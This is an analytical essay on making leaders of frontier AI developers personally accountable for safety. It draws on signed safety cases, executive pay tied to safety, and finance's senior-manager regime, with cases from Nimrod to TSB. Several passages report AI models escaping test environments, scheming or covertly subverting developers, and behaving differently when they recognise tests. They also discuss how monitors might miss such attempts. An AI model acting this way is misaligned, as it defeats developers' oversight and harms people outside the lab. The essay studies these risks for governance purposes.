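The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at each stage. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire risk from a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. At the handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated the duct's fire risk as tolerable. Haddon-Cave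 called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

Three organisations, one of them supposedly independent, had therefore approved the case. Most of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case documented what they already believed, so they had little reason to search 100 pages for a mistake. The ministry barely challenged BAE's work, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* also stresses.

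The Independent reported that Haddon-Cave named ten individuals, five from the ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. They included the officer who had signed off the safety case and two four-star officers, far above the project team. In a chapter reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, a veterans' association, he describes how organisational change and savings targets had pushed airworthiness down the ministry's agenda. Holding only the signatory to account would have missed the people who set those targets. This is an argument for frontier developers to review whoever sets the release date as well as whoever signs the safety case.

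People were named four years after the sign-off, so Nimrod cannot show how they would have behaved if they had expected to be named. It does show how hard it can be to prove a safety case wrong. Even after the loss of the aircraft and a long inquiry, BAE maintained that the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. An executive who stood to lose a bonus would probably dispute the findings at least as strongly.

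Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change them a great deal. He objected to their length, their obscure language, the routine outsourcing and the lack of input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The "home-grown" requirement is the most useful for AI, because a research lead whose own team wrote the case can't blame a contractor for it, though somebody outside the team still has to check it.

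The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* requires the people accountable for the risk to life from military flying to show in a safety case how they manage that risk. Yet the Authority, which regulates that flying, found that all too often the safety case was still just a store of evidence with no argument connecting it. Making someone accountable evidently did not ensure a good safety case, though the manual gives no before-and-after figures to show whether it helped.

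### Looking for reasons to say yes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and to explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage it, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. In 2017, Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander described accidents that followed what they called probative blindness, in which safety work makes people more confident but could not have revealed the danger.

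Both arguments fit Nimrod well, but they rest mainly on past accidents and on psychological research on other kinds of judgement. We can't tell from this evidence how much bias the safety case itself adds. Engineers who believe that an aircraft is safe would presumably also be biased when filling in a checklist.

A signature could make the bias worse. Once the leader has signed, a bad test result is evidence that she made a mistake as well as information about the model, and the experiments on accountability suggest that she would mostly defend her decision. She should therefore hear the best argument against the safety case before she signs.

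OpenAI's guidelines require the training team to respond to a colleague's written dissent, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. They also require a developer to be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a software vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case. The leader who signs the case shouldn't be the only person who can declare it invalid, because doing so would stop her own run and damage her own performance review.

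### Executives who certified their accounts

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people who signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, cheated less than those who signed at the bottom. One of their three experiments used mileage figures that drivers had given to a car insurer. In 2020, the same five researchers and two others published a set of replications, including a much larger repeat of one laboratory experiment, and found no such effect. A year later, other researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the original paper.

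The failed replication removes the best-known evidence that a developer could improve its safety cases by redesigning the form. It doesn't show that signatures are useless, because everyone in the comparison signed somewhere.

American company law offers a more serious test, because executives can be imprisoned for what they sign. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 302, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its financial reports and vouch for the internal controls behind them. Section 906 requires another certificate, with penalties of up to ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report and up to 20 for doing so wilfully.

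In the summer of 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that these certifications mostly did not sway investors. Haslem's explanation was that investors had already worked out which companies were good or bad (Florida State University, 2007). Bank shares did rise somewhat, perhaps because outsiders find banks harder to understand. But share prices show whether investors learned anything new from the certifications, and executives could have become more careful without investors noticing.

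Mastrolia (2009), in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality*, measured abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that has not arrived as cash and that the company's business and performance don't explain. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers have manipulated the figures. After sections 302 and 906 took effect, quarterly reporting improved at companies that had previously managed their earnings aggressively. Companies also became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts in the second, third and fourth quarters.

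Mastrolia used quarterly figures, which auditors review but don't audit in full, so better audits are a less obvious explanation for the improvement. They are still possible, because the Act also created a regulator for auditors, stopped them from selling many other services to the companies they audited, and strengthened audit committees. Section 404 required managers to assess their internal controls and, at larger companies, required the auditor to give an opinion on them too. Nearly every listed company had to certify at about the same time, so researchers lack a good comparison group. Executives had also just watched Enron collapse, and the most aggressive companies would probably have moved back towards the average without any new law. The certificates may well have helped, but nobody can say by how much.

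Managers also found other ways to reach their targets. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Act, managers manipulated accruals less but changed real business decisions more, for example by cutting research spending to raise that year's profit. Crews and Wilson's *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality* covers both kinds of manipulation in a review of nearly two decades of studies. Changing real decisions can leave the accounts accurate but the company worse off. Similarly, a research lead could keep her safety case accurate by moving a risky evaluation to an outside partner, where the case doesn't apply.

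A certificate can also protect executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 applied, after each had admitted errors in its accounts. The exempt companies were more likely to replace their chief executive but not their chief financial officer, who is more directly responsible for the accounts, so the researchers interpret the dismissals as largely symbolic. Companies that had complied with section 404 apparently had less need for a symbolic dismissal. Similarly, a board with an approved safety case on file may find it easier to keep the executive who signed it, whether or not she deserves to stay.

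The criminal penalties also have a gap, because prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the new rules, said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A legal comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argues for punishing recklessness too. A board can tell a research lead in advance that not knowing about a problem will count against her if a reasonable check would have revealed it.

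### The York appraisal

AI developers have much less to go on than accountants did in 2002, when bookkeeping rules had been developing for centuries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched since 2024 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The three work at the University of York, which has a long tradition of research on safety cases, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method.

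Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. Most of the AI literature focuses on whether to release a finished model, and the argument is often that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this to declaring an aircraft safe because it did not crash in testing. Aircraft engineers also base their safety argument on the design decisions they made to prevent a crash.

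A leader who signs only at release takes responsibility for choices that other people made months earlier, much as the ministry's team took over BAE's open hazards. She can check the test results, but she may not know that someone kept a flawed training task because replacing it would have taken a week. OpenAI's guidelines have the opposite gap, because they cover training but not deployment. A signatory at each stage would close both gaps if each had to tell the next what remained unresolved.

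Feakins and colleagues also find steps missing from the arguments. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without any explanation of why the evidence is enough. A signatory could later point out that every test result was accurate. The mistake would be in the inference from "our testers failed" to "nobody will succeed", which was not written in the document she signed.

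Feakins and colleagues would have developers list the hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept what remains. In British practice, the owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe looks infinitely severe, and they think this rule eases the problem. It is hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. To apply the rule, a risk owner would have to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and by signing she would vouch for that value too.

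They are also sceptical of a proposal for a developer's critics to write a risk case to set against the safety case. They object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. That is a fair point about terminology but a weak argument against having a second document, since the Nimrod case badly needed someone whose job was to argue the other side.

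The appraisal is a critique with a worked example, and it does not test whether its approach makes AI models safer. Nimrod's safety case also failed even though its industry had established methods. But the appraisal's warning about "paper safety", meaning documents that exist to approve a decision already made, applies especially when an executive's bonus depends on the document. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's former chief scientist, similarly worries about how safety cases affect people's thinking and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

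### Which claims could count against the person who signed?

The claim "This model is safe" is too broad to check. A reviewer needs smaller claims, each with a date and an agreed event that would refute it. Four examples come from OpenAI's work with outside assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. thezvi quotes the claims Apollo will assess. The table adds a fifth example, based on OpenAI's November statement about keeping models in training off the live internet.

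| Claim | What would refute it | Could a board hold it against the signatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training cannot reach the live internet | One logged connection | Yes, often within days |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One transcript of an attempt | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Another team's test that does | Mostly, if the case defines "strong" |
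| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An attempt that the monitors missed | Sometimes, because somebody has to find the attempt another way |
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Experiments that retrain the model without the suspect tasks | Rarely, because they are expensive and open to interpretation |

Events have already tested claims of the first kind. OpenAI now says that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) alone. Had a leader signed a statement in June that the sandbox would hold, the board would have known by the end of July whether the statement was true. It would still have had to ask whether she had good reason to believe it when she signed.

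Claims about rates need more data. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo that reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A leader could sign off on that figure, but it would only describe behaviour in the tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If a model tries to escape once in every 1,000 runs on average, there is about a 5% chance that it will make no attempt in 3,000 runs.

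The definition of harm can also make a claim impossible to disprove. One of the most influential papers on AI safety cases, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, focuses on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A leader who signed a safety case ruling out only such catastrophes would have been right throughout July 2026, even while hundreds of agents attacked another company. The board could show she was wrong only after a catastrophe, when taking back her bonus would hardly matter.

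A better approach is to have the leader sign many modest claims and say how confident she is in each. Suppose she puts 95% on each of 20 claims for the coming year, such as that no model will get past a particular barrier, or that the monitors will catch at least nine of ten staged escapes. She should expect one of the claims to fail, so one failure shouldn't count against her. If her figures were right and the claims were independent, five or more would fail only about once in 400 years. Five failures would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence, and the board could get it without waiting for a disaster. The board or an outside assessor should choose the claims, because a leader who chose her own could fill the list with easy ones.

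## What happened when companies tied executive pay to safety?

The nearest precedent for AI is Microsoft, which began tying part of its senior leaders' bonuses to cybersecurity in July 2024. Serious security failures and incidents such as AI models escaping from tests are both fairly rare, mostly hurt people outside the company and may stay hidden for months.

The change followed a 2023 attack in which Chinese state hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They breached 22 organisations and targeted hundreds of people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Claims Journal (2024). The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). In *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, Schneier (2024) quotes the board's conclusion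 that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

Microsoft promised in May 2024 that its leaders' pay would depend partly on security. Its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) says security would count for 10% of the chief executive's cash bonus and 16.67% for the other top executives whose pay the company must disclose. Microsoft merged two other non-financial categories to add security, so the weight of revenue and profit stayed the same.

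The new category did not yet apply in the year to June 2024, when the panel published its findings and Microsoft admitted that Russian hackers had read some of its leaders' email. Under the old formula, chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus would have been $10.66 million, 42% above target. He asked the directors to reduce it because of his personal accountability for security, and they cut it to $5.2 million. The four other named executives received their full bonuses.

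### What 10% was worth

The following year, the directors scored Nadella at 140% for security, on a scale where 100% meets the target and 200% is the maximum. His target bonus was $7.5 million, and the security score earned him $1.05 million. That was about 1% of his total pay, which Windows Central puts at $96.5 million.

The table compares security with some of the other things Microsoft paid him for.

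| Measure, year to June 2025 | Approximate worth to Nadella at target |
|---|---|
| Security | $750,000 |
| Revenue and operating income | $5.25 million |
| Growth in Xbox content and services | $7.5 million |
| Growth in Azure and other cloud services | $17.5 million |

The last two rows come from his $50 million of performance shares, which had no security measure. Growth at Xbox was therefore worth ten times as much to him as security, even though the company's directors call security its top priority. A serious breach could also hurt cloud sales and the share price, so he had more reason to care about security than the table shows, but the bonus gave him little extra reason.

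It is hard to tell whether he deserved 140% for security. Microsoft justified the score by citing the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, progress in six areas of its security programme, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals, most of which describes effort. The company listed indicators such as reducing risk and responding faster, but it published no numerical targets, so an outsider can't work out what would have earned him 60%. The directors did score security lower than his other two non-financial categories, which got 160% and 155%. If security had also scored 160%, he would have received $150,000 more.

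Microsoft can also claw back executives' pay, but mainly after it has to restate its accounts, or if the executive committed or knowingly ignored a significant legal or compliance violation. An executive who underestimated a security risk would probably keep their pay.

Nadella's total pay for the year to June 2026 was $90.6 million, about 6% less than the year before, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. She cites a report that weak Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus, but the bonus still rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Neither article mentions a security score.

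The year covered by that score began badly. In July 2025, hackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft linked some of the hackers to the Chinese state. It had issued a patch earlier that month, but the patch didn't fully fix the flaws. The directors should have either lowered Nadella's score for this or explained why they didn't.

Nobody can trace any change in Microsoft's security to the bonus. The company had started its security programme eight months before the new pay formula took effect, and it made security a factor in rewards for all its staff. It was also under pressure from angry government customers. Moving 34,000 engineers to security work suggests that Microsoft took security more seriously, but it might have done so without the bonus. The SharePoint attack doesn't prove that the bonus failed, because the flawed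 code may well have been older than the bonus.

### BP's best year for injuries

Oil companies have tied pay to safety for much longer, and their accidents show how the choice of measure can go wrong. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid escaped through a vent stack close to temporary offices, and the vapour ignited.

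The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2007 that costs had made up about half of the refinery's bonus formula in 2004 and safety about a tenth. The safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid. By that measure, 2004 was the best year in the refinery's history, with a rate about a third of the industry average, although three workers died there that year.

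A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its major hazards were under control. Refinery injuries come mostly from falls, cuts and strained backs, while explosions come from corroded pipes, broken instruments and bad startup procedures. A manager can therefore improve the injury rate by making everyone hold the handrail, without repairing any broken instruments.

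The recordable injury rate can also fall in a year when a disaster happens. The rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees do in a year. Suppose a company with 20,000 employees has 300 recordable injuries in one year, a rate of 1.5. The next year it has 250 ordinary injuries, and an explosion kills 11 people and injures 17. A death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches, so the total is 278 and the rate falls to 1.39. Executives whose bonuses depend on lowering the rate would get them that year.

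A frontier developer could repeat this mistake by counting how often users get past a chatbot's content filters. This happens often enough to measure, and effort would reduce the count. But the developer could halve it without making its test environments any harder for a model to escape.

BP's chief executive, John Browne, received a bonus of about £1.75 million for the year of the Texas City explosion. His bonus fell to about £900,000 for 2006, by which time a BP pipeline had also leaked in Alaska. BP made the cut only after the scale of its problems had become public, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was a penalty for Texas City.

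### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost anyone a day's work.

Safety made up a quarter of the annual bonus formula for Transocean's executives. The company measured it by the rate of recordable incidents and by their potential severity. The second measure seems to address the problem at Texas City, since a near miss with a heavy load would count for more than a twisted ankle. Yet the executives earned about two-thirds of their target safety bonus for 2010. In its proxy statement, Transocean acknowledged the deaths but called 2010 the best year for safety in its history,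 judged by those two measures.

After public criticism, Transocean apologised for the wording, and its top executives gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

After four employees died in separate accidents in 2009, Transocean's directors withheld all executive bonuses to show that they took safety seriously. Nine of the 11 people who died on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 worked for Transocean, yet the company punished its executives less than it had the year before. The directors had the power to override the bonus formula again but chose not to.

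BP withheld the 2010 bonus of Tony Hayward, its chief executive at the time of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. His successor, Bob Dudley, announced that safety would be the only criterion for employees' bonuses in the last quarter of the year. Three months is a very short time in which to observe rare accidents, so the bonuses could reward staff for repairs and inspections or for happening to have no accidents, even though using safety as the only criterion looks like the strongest link a company could make.

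BP then adopted better measures. It began basing executives' bonuses partly on the number of "tier 1 process safety events", the most serious leaks and releases from its equipment, whether or not anyone was hurt. BP reported 74 of these in 2011 and 20 in 2015. The improvement is probably real, since large leaks are hard to hide. But BP also sold Texas City and another large refinery in 2013, so it had fewer refineries where leaks could occur.

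### Boeing after the door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Factory workers had opened the panel so that colleagues could make a repair, then closed it without four bolts. Federal investigators later blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

Before the accident, Boeing based 75% of its annual bonuses on financial results and the other 25% on safety, quality and other operational goals. In March 2024, it raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% in the division that builds airliners. In its other divisions, financial results still counted for 75%, but safety and quality now made up all of the remaining 25%.

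A weight of 60% is unusually high, six times the weight Microsoft gave security in Nadella's bonus. Quality is also a more useful measure than injuries, because a missing bolt is a defect even if the panel never blows off. Boeing could find hundreds of such defects a year and learn from each. But inspectors may record fewer defects once their managers' bonuses depend on the number.

Dave Calhoun, the chief executive, declined his bonus for 2023 in response to the accident. It would have been worth about $2.8 million at target. His total reported pay for the year still rose to almost $33 million, from less than $23 million in 2022, mainly because of share awards.

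As at Microsoft, too much changed at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the bonus. The US aviation regulator limited how many 737s Boeing could build, a strike stopped production for weeks, and Calhoun left. If Boeing's aircraft now leave the factory with fewer defects, the production limit explains it at least as well as the pay formula does. The limit removed much of the reward for speed, which should help, according to the theory of multiple tasks.

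### Do safety targets reduce harm?

One company's record can't show the effect of tying executive pay to safety, so researchers compare many companies. The comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to adopt safety targets, and those that do may be unusually dangerous, unusually careful or recovering from a scandal.

A safety bonus that does nothing can still look effective, because accidents usually fall after an unusually bad year. Suppose a company averages 10 serious accidents a year, has 16 in a bad year and then ties its executives' pay to safety. The next year it will probably have about 10 again, a fall of 38%, even if nobody changed anything.

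Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor studied large American companies using data from 2004 to 2013. In a 2019 paper, they reported that companies' emissions fell and their market value rose after they tied executive pay to social and environmental goals. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, such as those between a mine and a software company. But a board intent on reform may have made other changes in the same year it changed the bonus, and those could explain the results. The study's measures also cover much more than safety, so it is only indirect evidence about accidents.

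Karen Maas found in 2018 that including social targets in executive pay was not associated with better social performance overall, but using quantified targets was. This is a reason to doubt Microsoft's unquantified security score. However, companies that can state a precise target may already manage the problem well, so the targets may not have caused the better performance.

There is better evidence that financial targets can make work more dangerous. For *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied American injury records. In companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, about one employee in 24 suffered an injury or illness at work in a year, compared with about one in 27 in companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. The rate was around 12% higher in the first group, where managers had probably strained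 to reach the forecast.

Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably did not have the most injuries, as they would have if busy years were simply raising both profits and injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at companies that only just met their forecasts. The link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries did more to raise a company's insurance premiums. Managers presumably had less freedom to cut corners at unionised companies, and less to gain from it where injuries raised premiums more.

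Their result supports paying less for whatever competes with safety, though they didn't study safety bonuses. Based on that result, the board of a frontier developer could also check its own records to see whether incidents cluster around models that only just met their launch dates. If they do, the deadline bonus is probably doing more damage than a small safety bonus can repair.

The best-controlled comparison is of disclosure rather than pay. Since 2010, a US law has required listed companies that own mines to include safety violations in their financial reports, although anyone could already look them up on the regulator's website. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report to investors. They found in 2017 that the requirement reduced both violations and injuries by more than a tenth, but also reduced productivity. Companies didn't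 choose to be covered, so selection bias is less of a concern. Executives apparently became more careful because investors would read about the violations, even though their bonus formulas hadn't changed.

### Bebchuk and Tallarita's dilemma

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita are the best-known critics of social targets in executive pay. Their paper *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022) examined the use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets at the large companies in the S&P 100 index. Just over half used such targets, usually for a small part of the chief executive's pay.

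Critics mainly object that the targets are narrow and hard to verify. A company may pay executives for fewer injuries while ignoring wages, suppliers or pollution in the local river, and critics argue that executives will neglect whatever the targets leave out. They also say most of the targets are too vague for outsiders to check whether an executive earned the money, so boards that are too friendly with their chief executives could use the targets to pay them more for ordinary work.

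Later evidence makes the second objection more convincing. Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that in 2023 only about 2% of large American companies with ESG targets missed all of them, while 22% missed all their financial targets. It's more likely that boards set easy ESG targets than that executives tried harder to meet them. Microsoft's 140% fits this pattern, though one score isn't enough to show that the directors were generous.

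The strongest defence of letting boards use discretion over pay is that no formula covers everything a board cares about. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 1994 that an employer can use its own judgement to correct the distortions that a precise measure creates. An honest board at Transocean, for example, could have withheld bonuses because of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, despite the company's excellent incident rate. The argument only works if executives trust the board to judge fairly, because a court can't enforce a promise to use good judgement.

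Shira Cohen and three colleagues defend ESG targets with evidence from a 2023 study of listed companies in many countries. They found that the use of these targets varies between companies and industries roughly as we would expect if boards use them where they are most relevant. If the targets were only an excuse to raise pay, we would expect companies to use them regardless of relevance. Still, a board could choose a relevant subject and then set an easy target, so both sides may be right.

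It is hard to meet both objections at once. A board can answer the complaint about vagueness with a precise number such as the injury rate, but that narrows the target. Judging safety as a whole gives the board more room to be generous. Transocean's formula was too narrow, and Microsoft's score left too much room for generosity. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that companies should be wary of such targets altogether. That seems too strong for frontier developers, because an executive with no safety target still has equity, and Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that financial pressure alone can make safety worse.

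### Measure, weight and discretion

Of these choices, the choice of measure should come first. If Texas City had given its injury rate a weight of 60% instead of about 10%, managers would have had even more reason to work on handrails and no more reason to repair the instruments in the tower. BP's later count of leaks was better because it tracked the hazard itself, even when nobody was hurt. The AI equivalent would be the number of times a model crossed a boundary meant to contain it, even if it did nothing afterward.

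Once a company has a decent safety measure, its weight begins to matter, and a board should calculate that weight as a share of total pay. Microsoft's 10% applied only to the annual bonus and falls to about 1% when share awards are included. Boeing's 60% also applied only to annual bonuses, which are a small part of its chief executive's pay. A board that wants security to matter as much to the chief executive as Xbox does will have to tie share awards to security.

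The largest penalties in these cases were discretionary. Nadella gave up $5.46 million in 2024, more than three times the most he could earn in a year from the security category. Calhoun declined an entire bonus. But both men volunteered, and a board can't rely on executives to propose their own penalties. Transocean's directors imposed a penalty themselves in 2009, yet they didn't override the formula a year later, when they had far more reason to intervene.

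One possible explanation is the lawsuits. When Transocean decided on its 2010 bonuses, it was fighting over who should pay for the disaster, and withholding executives' safety bonuses could have looked like an admission of fault. There is no public evidence that this influenced the directors. OpenAI's board would face the same problem today, because California is suing the company over the Hugging Face attack and could cite any cut in an executive's pay. Making that cut would be easier if the board had written down before the incident that an escape from a test environment reduces the bonus, regardless of who is to blame.

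## What did finance learn from holding senior managers personally accountable?

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators could fine a bank, but they struggled to hold the people who ran it responsible for its failures. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The five OpenAI leaders who might answer for what happened in July 2026 could also claim ignorance or point to collective decisions.

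Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

### From approval to "reasonable steps"

Before a leader takes the job, the bank must satisfy itself that she is honest, competent and financially sound, and ask her employers over the past six years for references. It then applies to the regulators for approval. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and interviewed about 5% of candidates. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, presumably in some cases because the PRA had indicated it would refuse.

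The bank also writes a statement of her responsibilities. Some come with the post. For example, the head of operations is responsible for technology. Others, such as outsourcing or the whistleblowing procedure, can go to any suitable senior manager, as long as someone has them. The bank combines the statements into a map, which makes gaps easier to spot. If OpenAI had drawn such a map in May 2026, it would have had to decide who was responsible for passing warnings between departments.

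A senior manager must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the bank under control and within the rules. If the bank breaks a rule there, regulators can penalise her personally, but they must prove that the bank broke the rule, that she was responsible for that area, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. A 2013 law would have presumed her guilty unless she proved that she had taken those steps, but Parliament abandoned that version in 2016.

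What counts as reasonable conduct by a senior manager depends on the firm's size and complexity and on how long she has been in the job. A disaster at a bank doesn't by itself mean that its senior managers breached their duty, and in principle a manager can breach it even in a year when the bank was lucky. This standard is much closer to judging an executive on her decisions than to counting incidents.

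A much larger group of staff below the senior managers could do serious harm. The regulators don't approve their appointments, but the bank has to certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

### Bonuses that stay at risk

Separate rules require banks to defer part of their senior managers' bonuses and to pay a substantial portion in instruments such as the bank's own shares. The bank can reduce or cancel the deferred part before paying it (malus) and recover what it has already paid (clawback). The grounds include misconduct, serious error and a material failure of risk management, so a board does not have to prove that the executive was dishonest.

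Under the rules in force for most of the past decade, senior managers received their first deferred bonus payment after three years and their last after seven. The bank could claw back a bonus for seven years, or ten if an investigation was still open. In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years, partly because banks complained that they were losing recruits to New York.

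Deferring a bonus for four years can be too short if the board waits for the regulator. TSB's computer systems failed in April 2018, but the Prudential Regulation Authority did not fine the executive responsible until April 2023. By then, a bonus awarded in early 2018 with a four-year deferral would have been paid in full. But TSB published a law firm's review of the failure in November 2019, when most of that bonus would still have been unpaid. A board that runs its own investigation can therefore use a shorter deferral.

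### TSB's migration weekend

TSB is a British retail bank that split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it onto a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, to build and run the platform, and SABIS relied on 85 suppliers.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS, as the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. Nobody could later dispute whose job it was. (He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, which may have made it harder for him to distrust what SABIS told him.)

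TSB postponed the migration from November 2017, with Abarca's strong support. The board approved a new plan nearly a month after the bank had announced that the migration would happen in early 2018. That plan soon fell behind schedule. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that an April migration would depart from three of the principles TSB had adopted to keep the migration safe. The services that had already moved to the new platform had all run into problems.

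On 5 April, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready. It said some tests were unfinished, and three of its four most critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready too. The fourth confirmed on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its right to a copy of the Lloyds system. SABIS had not passed the suppliers' own confirmations on to TSB, and all but one contained caveats about unfinished work.

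TSB's senior executives then signed attestations that their departments were ready. These were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS that ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received 972 pages in support of going ahead, but not the letter from SABIS.

TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but customers had trouble using their accounts online, by phone and in all 550 branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not resolve the last problems until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

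The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, much of which described what SABIS expected to happen rather than what it had done. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He could have asked for an updated letter once the remaining tests were finished, checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers, or formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong, but he did none of these.

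The PRA started with 15% of his £777,357 income for the tax year before the migration, a percentage that reflected seriousness, which gave £116,600. He got a 30% discount for settling early, so he paid £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' income. The bank's fine was almost 600 times as large.

Frontier developers also rely on assurances from suppliers, such as the partner that left Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations connected to the internet. If an Anthropic executive had accepted a letter from that partner saying the evaluations were isolated, the Abarca case suggests that a reviewer should ask her whether the letter described a test or an expectation, and whether she asked anyone to check if the evaluations could reach the internet.

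The failure at TSB happened despite the 972 pages of paperwork, more than 40 consultants' reports, a risk team and an internal audit department. The PRA imposed its penalty for not asking a question about one letter.

### Jes Staley's letter

Jes Staley's case concerned candour rather than care. Staley was chief executive of Barclays when the FCA asked the bank about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. He approved a reply that claimed the two were not close and misstated when they had last been in contact. In emails, he had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

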